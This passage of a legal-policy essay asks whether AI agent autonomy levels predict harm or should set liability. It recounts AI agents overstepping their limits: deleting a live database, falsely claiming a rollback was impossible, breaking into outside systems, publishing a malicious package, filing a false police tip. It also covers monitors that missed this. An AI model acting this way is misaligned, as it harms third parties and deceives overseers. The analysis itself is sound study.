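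The wording of a request shows what the user left open, but not who was best placed to decide it. For example, the company's administrators knew which databases were live and could have set that limit once for every agent, instead of relying on each engineer to remember it.

Vague targets make mistakes more likely, but an agent's reach can easily matter more. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, agents that acted hit a wrong target 9.6% of the time with the clearest references and 75.1% with the vaguest. If a mistake costs $100 on a scratch copy and $500,000 on the live database, as in the earlier example, the expected harm would be about $75 for the vaguest request on the scratch copy and about $48,000 for the clearest request on the live database.

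Users and developers could both game the measure. If liability moved to the developer as requests became vaguer, an engineer would have an incentive to type only "sort out the database". Agency law discourages this, because a principal who grants wide discretion is bound by whatever the agent reasonably does with it. By analogy, the user would be liable when the agent acts on a reasonable reading of a vague request, and the developer would be liable when the reading is unreasonable.

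A developer could shift blame to the user by demanding detailed instructions, whether through a long form or terms of service that make the user responsible for anything left unsaid. Few users could supply all that detail at the start. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients often revealed requirements only after the work was under discussion. An agent could also ask its user too many questions, but *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask about things that affect the task and that users can answer. It matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

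A regulator could penalise excessive questioning directly. The main score in HiL-Bench combines the share of gaps an agent asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant, so an agent that needs 50 questions to cover four of five gaps scores 14.5%. A developer whose agent scored that low would have a weak case for blaming a user who stopped answering.

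## Incidents in which the level did not predict the harm

Approval, supervision and instruction specificity are imperfect measures, but a level built from them could still help the law if agents that cause serious harm mostly had high levels and harmless agents mostly had low ones. Real incidents offer a rough check of this. Each incident below gets a grade for approval, supervision, instructions, reach and reversibility, and an overall level on Feng and colleagues' scale. At level 4, the user approves consequential actions, and at level 5, the user can only watch and switch the agent off.

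### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, which meant that nothing was supposed to change. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them.

That directive should have put the agent at level 4 or lower, since Lemkin would have seen each change first. But it was only an instruction in a conversation, which no software enforced. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was developing a "planning-only" mode, in which users could work with the agent without risking live code. Lemkin had apparently tried to create a similar restriction by instructing the agent, since the product did not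 yet offer one as a setting. An assessor going by the product's design would have graded the agent close to level 5, while Lemkin had reason to think it was much more restrained.

The agent was also wrong about whether the deletion could be reversed. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. If he had believed the agent and given up, the loss would have become permanent. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent, so anyone who graded the incident from that entry would also have misjudged its reversibility.

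Replit's main fix addressed what the agent could access. Masad's team began separating development databases from live ones the following weekend, and Tom's Hardware reports that a code freeze was supposed to hold from then on.

### Four tests that reached the open internet

AI companies use capture-the-flag exercises to test how well their models can attack computer systems. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models doing such exercises broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

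- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. The model then got into a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. This happened in four separate runs. The model downloaded users' records, and in the run that Anthropic studied most closely it deleted a user's account.
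- An internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its own target shut down on a timer. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It went on to enter a third party's machine, change the settings and read one person's personal information.

All seven runs were at level 5. Each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human turns. Even level 5 overstates the human role, because nobody was watching. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account of the intrusions, lists real-time monitoring among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner.

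The instructions were specific about the goal but set no limits on where to look for the secret information. Anthropic's later experiments cast doubt on its view in July that a prompt explaining which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had received, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run had nearly 1,900 actions, so a limit stated at the start could have been much further back than that. It might still have worked better than these figures suggest, since the model would not yet have committed to a plan, but the replays did not test that.

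Opus 4.7 responded more to limits. In replays from its run, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. When the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading data. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

The Opus 4.6 version recognised that the exercise had become impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried seven more times before the run ended. An agent at level 4 is supposed to contact its user when it gets stuck, and this one did roughly that, but nobody was there to answer. A working exit might have prevented more than one of the incidents. When researchers replayed the internal model's run with an explicit, penalty-free way to end the task, the model quit every time within four turns of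 finding that its target was gone. A developer could add such an exit without changing the agent's level.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario and ran other models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. All the models had the same freedom, so they would have had the same level on most scales. Before doing anything harmful, the newer models stated correctly that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

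### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was taking an automated test that required it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for tips. The model filled in the form, writing that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

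According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The list was careful by the standards of most requests to agents, yet the model took a harmful action that it did not cover. The person who wrote the list probably used "destructive" to mean damage to websites, though a false witness statement is arguably destructive too.

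Very little harm followed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that police criticised the company for the delay.

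The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models ran commands on an outside server or obtained data that was supposed to require a fee. Anthropic says all of these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the intrusions.

### The grades side by side

Only the Replit deletion happened to a customer. The table therefore adds the request to "clean up old branches" described earlier, which came from ordinary software work. "Unknown" marks details missing from the published accounts.

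| Incident | Level | Approval of the harmful action | Supervision | Instructions | Reach | Reversible | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | 4 or lower by instruction, about 5 by design | Demanded by the user, not enforced | Unknown | Firm limits | Live database | Yes | Temporary loss of the database |
| Mythos 5 | 5 | None | None live | Clear goal, no limits | Open internet | No | Package ran on 15 systems, one company's database entered |
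| Opus 4.7 | 5 | None | None live | Clear goal, no limits | Open internet | Not for the copied data; unknown for the account | Users' records copied, an account deleted |
| Internal research model | 5 | None | None live | Clear goal, no limits | Open internet | Not for the copied files | Outside systems entered, files copied |
| Opus 4.6 version | 5 | None | None live | Clear goal, no limits | Open internet | Settings yes, privacy no | Settings changed, one person's data read |
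| Police tip | Probably 5 | None reported | Unknown | Vague goal, several limits | Public websites | Unknown | A spam entry in police records |
| Old branches | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Vague goal, no limits | Shared server | Probably, if a copy existed | Unknown |

Level 5 incidents include both a spam tip in a police database and the copying of a company's user records. The Replit agent, which Lemkin had tried to hold to a lower level, deleted a whole live database. An agent's reach predicts the harm somewhat better, since the intrusions needed an open connection and the Replit deletion needed access to live data. But the spam tip also went out over the open web, so reach does not reliably predict the harm either.

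The harm an incident caused is an imperfect measure of how dangerous it was, though. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the Mythos 5 package belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them, but ordinary programmers could have installed it too. If the police website had not marked the tip as spam, a detective might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or an innocent person might have come under suspicion. A defender of the scales could fairly say that a level should be judged against what an agent was likely to do, and that people were lucky in some of these cases. Luck does not explain, however, why the level stayed the same when the simulated scenario was run with safer models.

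### Why the level missed the danger

In most of these cases the agent had more permissions than its task required. A coding assistant did not need permission to delete a live database during a freeze, and an exercise against a fictional company did not need internet access. Such excess permissions, like the stray password in the deletion case, hardly change the agent's autonomy level.

In the intrusions, Anthropic and Irregular, which were in charge, also wrongly believed that the exercises were sealed off. A careful assessor who read the documentation before the tests would have recorded high autonomy and, wrongly, almost no reach.

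It is less clear whether the models shared that false belief. Anthropic's July account described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told that everything they encountered was simulated. The September assessment withdrew much of that. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs only three times. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but continued because it assumed the exercise must include it. The same network gap therefore led to different mistakes, and closing it would have prevented the harm from all of them.

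Some of the actions could not be undone. Replit could restore Lemkin's tables, but nobody can reverse the disclosure of a stranger's personal information once someone has read it. Whether people can undo an action also depends on what they know at the time, as the agent's false report about the rollback showed.

Late detection gave the harm more time to grow, because a company that doesn't know its passwords have been copied has no reason to change them. Anthropic started looking in late July and found three intrusions within a day, but the earliest of them dated from April. A fourth, from January, came to light in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything.

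Automated supervision would have helped in some of these incidents. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably catch this behaviour in its tests, and the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because the model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor, like the model, treated this as true. A run can be at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale whether it has good live blocking or no monitoring at all.

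### Closed environments

Feng and colleagues had suggested that the highest autonomy might be justified in closed environments. This is sensible, because an agent that can reach only invented data on an isolated machine cannot damage anything real, and asking a person to approve each step of a 30-hour exercise would be tedious and probably useless. Anthropic believes that the intrusions would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

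The incidents don't refute this advice, because the environments were not closed. Two companies had assumed for months that they were, without verifying every route to the internet, and the case for giving the models full autonomy rested on that assumption. A certificate of the kind Feng and colleagues propose, which applies only to a particular environment, would have given little assurance here unless somebody had tested the network before issuing it and again after every change.

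A model can also take unauthorised actions when its internet access is intended. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of such actions in a separate test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. The problem there was the limits on what the model could do with the connection, rather than a mistake about whether it had one.

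### The reply that levels only describe control

Defenders of the scales can answer that a level is meant to describe how much control a person has, not to measure risk. SAE International says much the same about its driving levels. On this view, Feng and colleagues' scale classified the intrusions correctly, because it puts all seven runs at its highest level and no person was controlling any of them.

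An autonomy scale can be sound without predicting harm. But a legal rule that attaches consequences to the level needs a reason for choosing that fact over others.

A court has a better reason than a regulator to consider the level, because it wants to know who was in control and a level at least describes control. In the intrusions, the level would correctly indicate that no one approved the attacks. But it would omit the forms of control that mattered most: who connected the network, who wrote a prompt without limits and who was responsible for the broken exit. Anthropic and Irregular made those decisions before the runs began. In the Replit case, the level depends on whether Lemkin's typed order counts as control, which is close to the question the court would have to decide anyway. The level is therefore still useful as one piece of evidence, but the court would need the rest of the record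 to decide who should pay.

If autonomy levels describe only control and don't measure danger, a regulator who uses them to trigger a rule needs separate evidence that level and danger are linked. Some proponents treat the levels as both descriptions of control and indicators of risk. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk increases with autonomy, and Liu and colleagues put every agent at the top level into their top risk tier. Anyone who defends the scales as only descriptions of control must either prove the link or stop inferring risk from level. The driving cases and the risk scores from ordinary use, both described earlier, give little reason to assume the link.

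Lack of human control probably did contribute to the harm. No person approved the harmful action in any of the incidents with a reasonably full record. A person asked to approve "publish this package on the public internet" might well have refused, and the Opus 4.6 version would have benefited from having someone to talk to. The autonomy level reflects this lack of control, but it is the same whether or not an exercise is sealed off from outside systems, and that accounted for most of the difference in danger.

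### What the incidents cannot establish

Incidents become public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. Lemkin had an audience and posted screenshots. Anthropic began looking for intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The old-branches example is known because Anthropic keeps an internal log, and most companies that use agents publish nothing similar.

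Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to an intrusion. That rate is uncertain because the review missed the set of runs that contained the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe, but most of those transcripts probably involved no internet access, so the search does not improve the estimate of how often an agent with internet access causes harm.

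*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents in the October cases nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed, and that the review was still going on. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell how rare a bad form like the police tip was.

Knowing the rate would still not be enough, because there is no rate at other levels to compare it with. Anthropic runs its capture-the-flag exercises without people, so every intrusion was bound to be at level 5. To find out whether the level predicts harm, researchers would need to run the same model many times at several levels, with the same task and permissions, and count what went wrong at each. The incidents can prove that agents at the same level differ enormously in the harm they do, but not how often a regulator who relied on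 the level would be wrong.

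## How an autonomy level would work in liability law

A court needs to know who could have prevented the harm. It does not need an autonomy level to predict harm, because the harm has already happened. The argument for using levels in liability law is that a user with less control over an agent should pay for less of the harm it causes.

### The argument from control

In a negligence claim, a court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. Interface argues that the answer depends on what that person was able to do. A court can fairly expect a user who directs each step of a task to notice a wrong one, but it can expect much less of a user who enters a goal and comes back an hour later. In the second case, the agent's developers had more influence over the outcome, because they decided how it interprets goals and when it stops. On this view, a court can use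 an autonomy level to estimate how much control each side had.

Interface also wants to spare victims from having to work out which company in a long supply chain made the mistake, so it would often hold everyone it classes as a developer jointly responsible. It suggests insurers could pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The brief is inconsistent about the level at which liability starts to shift from users to developers. In its summary, users carry most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, and the shift begins at level 3. In the main text, liability stays with users through level 3 and shifts only at levels 4 and 5. A company with a level 3 agent therefore cannot tell from the brief whether it would still carry most of the liability.

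Interface would consider strict liability at level 5, and perhaps at level 4, but it does not specify who would be liable. Its examples of strict liability for dangerous things are dogs and chemical plants, where the dog's owner or the plant's operator pays. By that analogy, the retailer would be strictly liable for the deletion because it ran the agent, even though the brief wants liability to move furthest towards the developer at level 5.

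### What British vehicle law supports

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has a single self-driving test, and liability under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 depends on whether the car was driving itself. Neither Act classifies vehicles by level of autonomy, although Interface claims that both do and presents British law as a precedent. Both Acts do move responsibility away from the person in the car, as Interface's brief says, but they do so at one threshold and therefore offer little support for a gradual transfer over five levels.

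The brief also misapplies a term from the 2024 Act. It justifies leaving liability with users at levels 1 to 3 by saying that the Act makes users liable when they are "in charge" of the vehicle. But under the Act, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, as the brief correctly explains elsewhere.

Interface acknowledges that no authority approves agents before companies deploy them. It concludes that users must take more care in choosing an agent and that developers must provide better information about safety. That conclusion is sensible, but the lack of official approval weakens the analogy with cars, since the official safety check justifies the immunity of the person in the car.

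*Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots, recommends that policymakers define something like the same Act's authorised self-driving entity, so that the law names a responsible organisation in advance. Legislators could do that for software agents without assigning them autonomy levels.

### Choosing autonomy to escape liability

If users paid less in damages as autonomy rose, they would have a reason to choose the most autonomous agent they could find. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else bears the cost.

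The figures from the earlier example show how strong the incentive could be. On the live database, the expected harm was $10,000 a run without approval and $8,640 when approval came from engineers who caught as few bad commands as Anthropic's testers. Suppose a statute made the retailer pay 80% of the loss at level 3 and 20% at level 5, and switching off approval moved the agent from level 3 to level 5.

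| Setting | Expected harm per run | Retailer pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on, level 3 | $8,640 | $6,912 | $1,728 |
| Approval off, level 5 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

Switching approval off would increase the total expected harm by $1,360 a run but cut the retailer's share by $4,912. Keeping approval on would save the retailer money only if its engineers caught more than three-quarters of the bad commands, even ignoring the cost of their time. The rule would also weaken the incentive to limit the agent's reach. Moving the agent to a scratch copy would prevent almost all of the $10,000, but at level 5 the retailer would save only about $2,000 of that.

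The developer could respond by charging more for the autonomous setting, or by requiring customers to keep approval on for live systems. These terms might restore much of the retailer's incentive to be careful, if the developer could find out how the retailer was using the agent.

Interface raises the moral hazard problem itself and answers that users should keep a duty of care when they decide to deploy an agent, choose which one to use and oversee it. It calls for a division of liability that leaves neither side "fully off the hook". Under that duty, a retailer that switched approval off and left a live password within the agent's reach would have to pay for its carelessness, whatever the agent's autonomy level.

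This answers the objection, but it also means that the autonomy level no longer determines the outcome of the case. The court would have to ask an ordinary negligence question, whether it was careless to run this agent on this system with these permissions.

The duty may also be hard to enforce. It resembles an employer's liability for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an employee, which covers only foreseeable harm, so a user could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt questions whether a limit to foreseeable harm suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable and hard to observe.

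That argument would be weak in the deletion case, because something very similar has already happened. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. When a coding agent working in a test environment had a problem with its credentials, it found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. A retailer that leaves a password in an agent's working folder after that incident would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

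Like users, the companies that design and operate agents have an incentive to emphasise the agents' autonomy. Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* that if liability depended mainly on culpability, they could point to that autonomy to absolve themselves. Operators could then avoid liability by failing to control their own programs.

### California's rule against blaming the agent

California has dealt with part of this problem without using levels. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, nobody who developed, modified or used an AI system can defend against a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule would apply to the developer, the retailer and the engineer. The statute defines AI systems as varying in their level of autonomy, but the same rule applies to all of them.

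Under AB 316, a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability. The trade group TechNet objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, replied that the bill only removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California. The analysis cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a nonexistent discount. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and a tribunal rejected that argument.

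Defendants in California can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The retailer cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that it could not have foreseen the deletion or that the developer was more to blame. The agent's autonomy could be relevant to both arguments. The committee's analysis quotes the view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the final text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. Courts will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability becomes a prohibited argument about autonomy.

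A statute that reduced users' liability at level 5 would be hard to reconcile with AB 316, because a user who relied on the level would be making nearly the argument that California prohibits. Federal policy may be moving in the same direction. Brinsa reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

Contract law has disregarded human approval for much longer. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a 1999 Australian statute under which a contract made by an automated system is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a model law for American states from the same year also validates contracts formed by electronic agents. If the retailer's agent orders 500 chairs within the scope of its job, the retailer generally has to pay for them, whether or not anyone approved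 the order.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text, summarised in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, said "after 9 December". Neither this directive nor the old one, which covers only products from before that date, would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

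A product is defective under the new directive if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. To decide this, courts consider the product's design, labelling and instructions, its foreseeable use, and any ability to keep learning after release. Autonomy level is not one of these factors.

Under the directive, a company that sells another developer's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that such a company would be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, makes the client bear its agent's losses. The directive prohibits contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, but only for losses the directive covers.

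In the deletion case, nobody would receive compensation under the directive. The retailer cannot claim for its business records, and customers who never received their orders lost money rather than their own property or data. If the agent had instead deleted customers' family photographs, and a court found the agent defective, the developer would owe those customers full compensation. The retailer's failure to secure the password would not reduce that amount, because a manufacturer owes the victim the same compensation even when a third party's mistake contributed to the damage. The developer might then recover some of the money from the retailer under national law. The customers' compensation would be the same whether or not anyone had approved the deletion.

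The directive also helps claimants who cannot see a company's records. If a claimant has a plausible case and the company does not disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Companies can rebut both presumptions. These rules address the verification problem more directly than an autonomy level would, because a claimant would need the company's records to prove the level.

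A level could still matter as part of how a developer presents its product. If the developer advertises an agent that always asks before deleting anything, customers have a right to expect that, and a version that sometimes deletes without asking is easier to call defective.

The directive probably would not cover tests like those in which Claude models broke into outside systems. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A company's first commercial use of its own product in the Union counts as putting it into service, but a test of an unreleased model outside the Union probably does not. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act that covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

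The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. According to Interface, the directive would have treated some uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, as high-risk and might have shifted the burden of proof to the developer for those uses. It therefore sorted systems by use rather than by autonomy.

The European Parliament debated in October 2026 whether to bring such rules back. Stanciuc reports that Socialists and Greens supported the idea, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members believed recent incidents had exposed legislative gaps. He said they worried that neither the public nor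 European businesses were fully protected when large AI companies' experiments caused harm.

### What courts have decided so far

Courts have begun to rule on software that acts for other people, but the main decisions do not settle who pays for damage that an agent causes by its own actions. The closest decision involves Perplexity's AI shopping agent, which logged in to users' Amazon accounts and bought things for them. In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop. It found that the users' permission was not enough without Amazon's authorisation, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

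The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated that order in August because it thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Rijo (2026) writes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The appeals court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

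The ruling treats the agent's access as the user's own, even though the agent carries out the steps. If courts applied the same reasoning to compensation, users would remain liable where Interface would shift liability to developers. But the case was about access to computers, and the court decided only whether to block the agent while the lawsuit continued.

Other rulings favour liability for the company that supplies the AI. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a court allowed discrimination claims to go ahead on the theory that the tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. PYMNTS notes that Workday could therefore be directly liable, not just the employers. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for false summaries in its AI search results. Google had argued that users could check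 the answers. A developer might similarly argue that an engineer could have checked a command, although a command can delete data, while a search summary only supplies information.

A lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' attacks on outside systems may produce a more relevant ruling. Anthropic has also described liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). Rossini argued in December that essential gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, 2026).

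### Rules that do not depend on levels

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. Many legal rules depend on what someone meant to do, so a company might escape those rules by using software, which has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin would judge the software's behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. In their view, a company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program.

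That approach works well in the deletion case. A competent human database administrator would not use a password found in a folder to delete tables without checking whether they were live. The agent's behaviour fell below that standard, whatever its autonomy level. However, the standard does not determine how much the developer and the retailer should each pay.

Vicarious liability would make the retailer pay, but the claim weakens as the agent becomes more autonomous. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that a system that calls one fixed function is clearly under control, while an agent that decides whether, when and in what order to act is harder to compare to an employee. A deployer could therefore protect itself by giving the agent more freedom. Making deployers liable for any agent they use would avoid this but would go beyond existing doctrine.

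In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt proposes two criteria for dividing liability among those who design, deploy and use agents: how well each could have prevented the harm, and what resources each has to repair it. The retailer could have prevented the deletion most easily by removing the password. A large developer might have far more money and could also add a safeguard that protects every customer. The criteria therefore point to different parties in this case, but both relate more closely to the purposes of liability than the number of approval prompts does.

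Strict liability gained support after the security incidents of summer 2026. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American courts could treat advanced AI like other ultrahazardous activities because it creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if agents can still harm outsiders when everyone takes reasonable care. Strict liability makes even a careful company pay for the harm it causes, which gives the company a reason to do less of the activity.

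In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The last effect is plausible because a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the service itself.

U.S. senators from both parties are also pushing for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. Altman's framework would apply because of a dangerous capability, so it would not cover a weak agent that ran unsupervised.

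*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to sort AI systems the way medieval English law sorted animals. The categories depend on how risky a system is and whether someone can be held accountable for it. A low-risk system with an owner is like a Pomeranian, and a high-risk system with an owner is like a pit bull, which needs stricter regulation. Low-risk systems without owners are like foxes, which the law mostly tolerates, and high-risk systems without owners are like wolves.

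Under this scheme, the retailer's agent would be a pit bull with an obvious owner when it works on the live database, and closer to a Pomeranian when it works on a scratch copy, even though its autonomy level is the same in both cases. The scheme captures this difference in danger, which autonomy levels miss. But it does not settle how to divide liability between the developer, as the dog's breeder, and the retailer, as its owner, which is what the two would argue about.

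### Who pays in the deletion case

Suppose the deletion costs $500,000. Customers lose $50,000 that they paid for orders they never received, and the retailer loses $450,000 in sales and repairs. The customers' simplest claim is against the retailer for breach of contract. They do not need to prove carelessness, and the agent's autonomy level is irrelevant. Once the retailer has refunded them, the dispute is over how much of the $500,000 it can recover from the developer.

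| Rule | Approval of every command | No approval | Does the level change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-based rule | Retailer, developer or both, depending on the grade | Mostly the developer, unless the retailer was careless | Yes |
| Negligence | Mostly the retailer | Mostly the retailer | Only as evidence |
| EU product liability | No compensation | No compensation | No |
| Vicarious liability of the deployer | Retailer | Retailer, unless a court finds too little control | Possibly, in the retailer's favour |
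| Strict liability of the operator | Retailer | Retailer | Only if the level defines which agents are dangerous |
| Strict liability of the developer | Developer | Developer | Only if the level defines which agents are dangerous |

The level-based rule is the most sensitive to the approval setting. If every command needs approval, the agent could be at level 2, 3 or 4 on Interface's scale, because the scale's variables conflict. At level 2, the retailer would bear most of the loss. The brief's summary and main text differ on level 3, but both move liability towards the developer at level 4. Under the invented percentages used earlier, the retailer would bear $400,000 at level 3 and $100,000 at level 5. That $300,000 difference could depend on whether an engineer clicked "approve" on a screen that did not show which database the commands would affect.

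In a negligence claim, a court would look at the precautions each party failed to take. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If a login that works only on the test server costs the retailer $200 and prevents nearly $10,000 of expected harm per run, the retailer was careless not to give the agent one, whether the engineer approves every action or none.

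The developer could also be partly at fault if it could cheaply have made the agent stop before a mass deletion or show which database it was connected to. Even then, the retailer might recover little, because its own carelessness would reduce the award, its losses are mostly economic, and the contract may limit what the developer owes.

Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide whether the defendant took enough precautions, but it would first have to decide whether the agent was dangerous enough for strict liability to apply. A statute that used level 5 as the test of danger would cover an agent that works on a scratch copy of a database and can do only $100 of damage. It would exclude an agent that works on the live database if an engineer approves its commands, even without reading them.

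### Evidence of care or a fixed rule

An autonomy level can affect a case as evidence of whether someone took reasonable care, or through a fixed rule that assigns liability. As evidence, a high level usually counts against a deployer, because a careful company that lets an agent run without approval should take other precautions, such as backups and restricted logins. Under Interface's fixed rule, however, the same high level reduces the deployer's share of liability.

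Evidence about autonomy can also be more precise than a grade, because it can show the settings at the moment of the deletion. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A record of those controls would help a careful company much more than a certificate that its agent was at level 3.

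With a fixed rule, companies could predict who would pay, insurers could set prices more easily, and fewer cases would need years of expert testimony. But predictability is valuable only if the rule usually puts liability on the right party. A rule that left all liability with the user at low autonomy levels would have protected Tesla from the *Benavides* verdict, whatever the jury thought of Autopilot's missing safeguards.

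As a compromise, a legislature could presume that the developer is responsible for harm by a level 5 agent unless the developer proves that the deployer was careless. This would help a victim who knows that the agent ran alone but not why it failed. It would help less when the parties disagree about the level, since proving the level requires the settings and logs from the time of the harm. If those records are missing, a rule like the EU's, which presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence, would help the victim in a similar way without anyone having to grade the agent.

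## How an autonomy level would work in oversight rules

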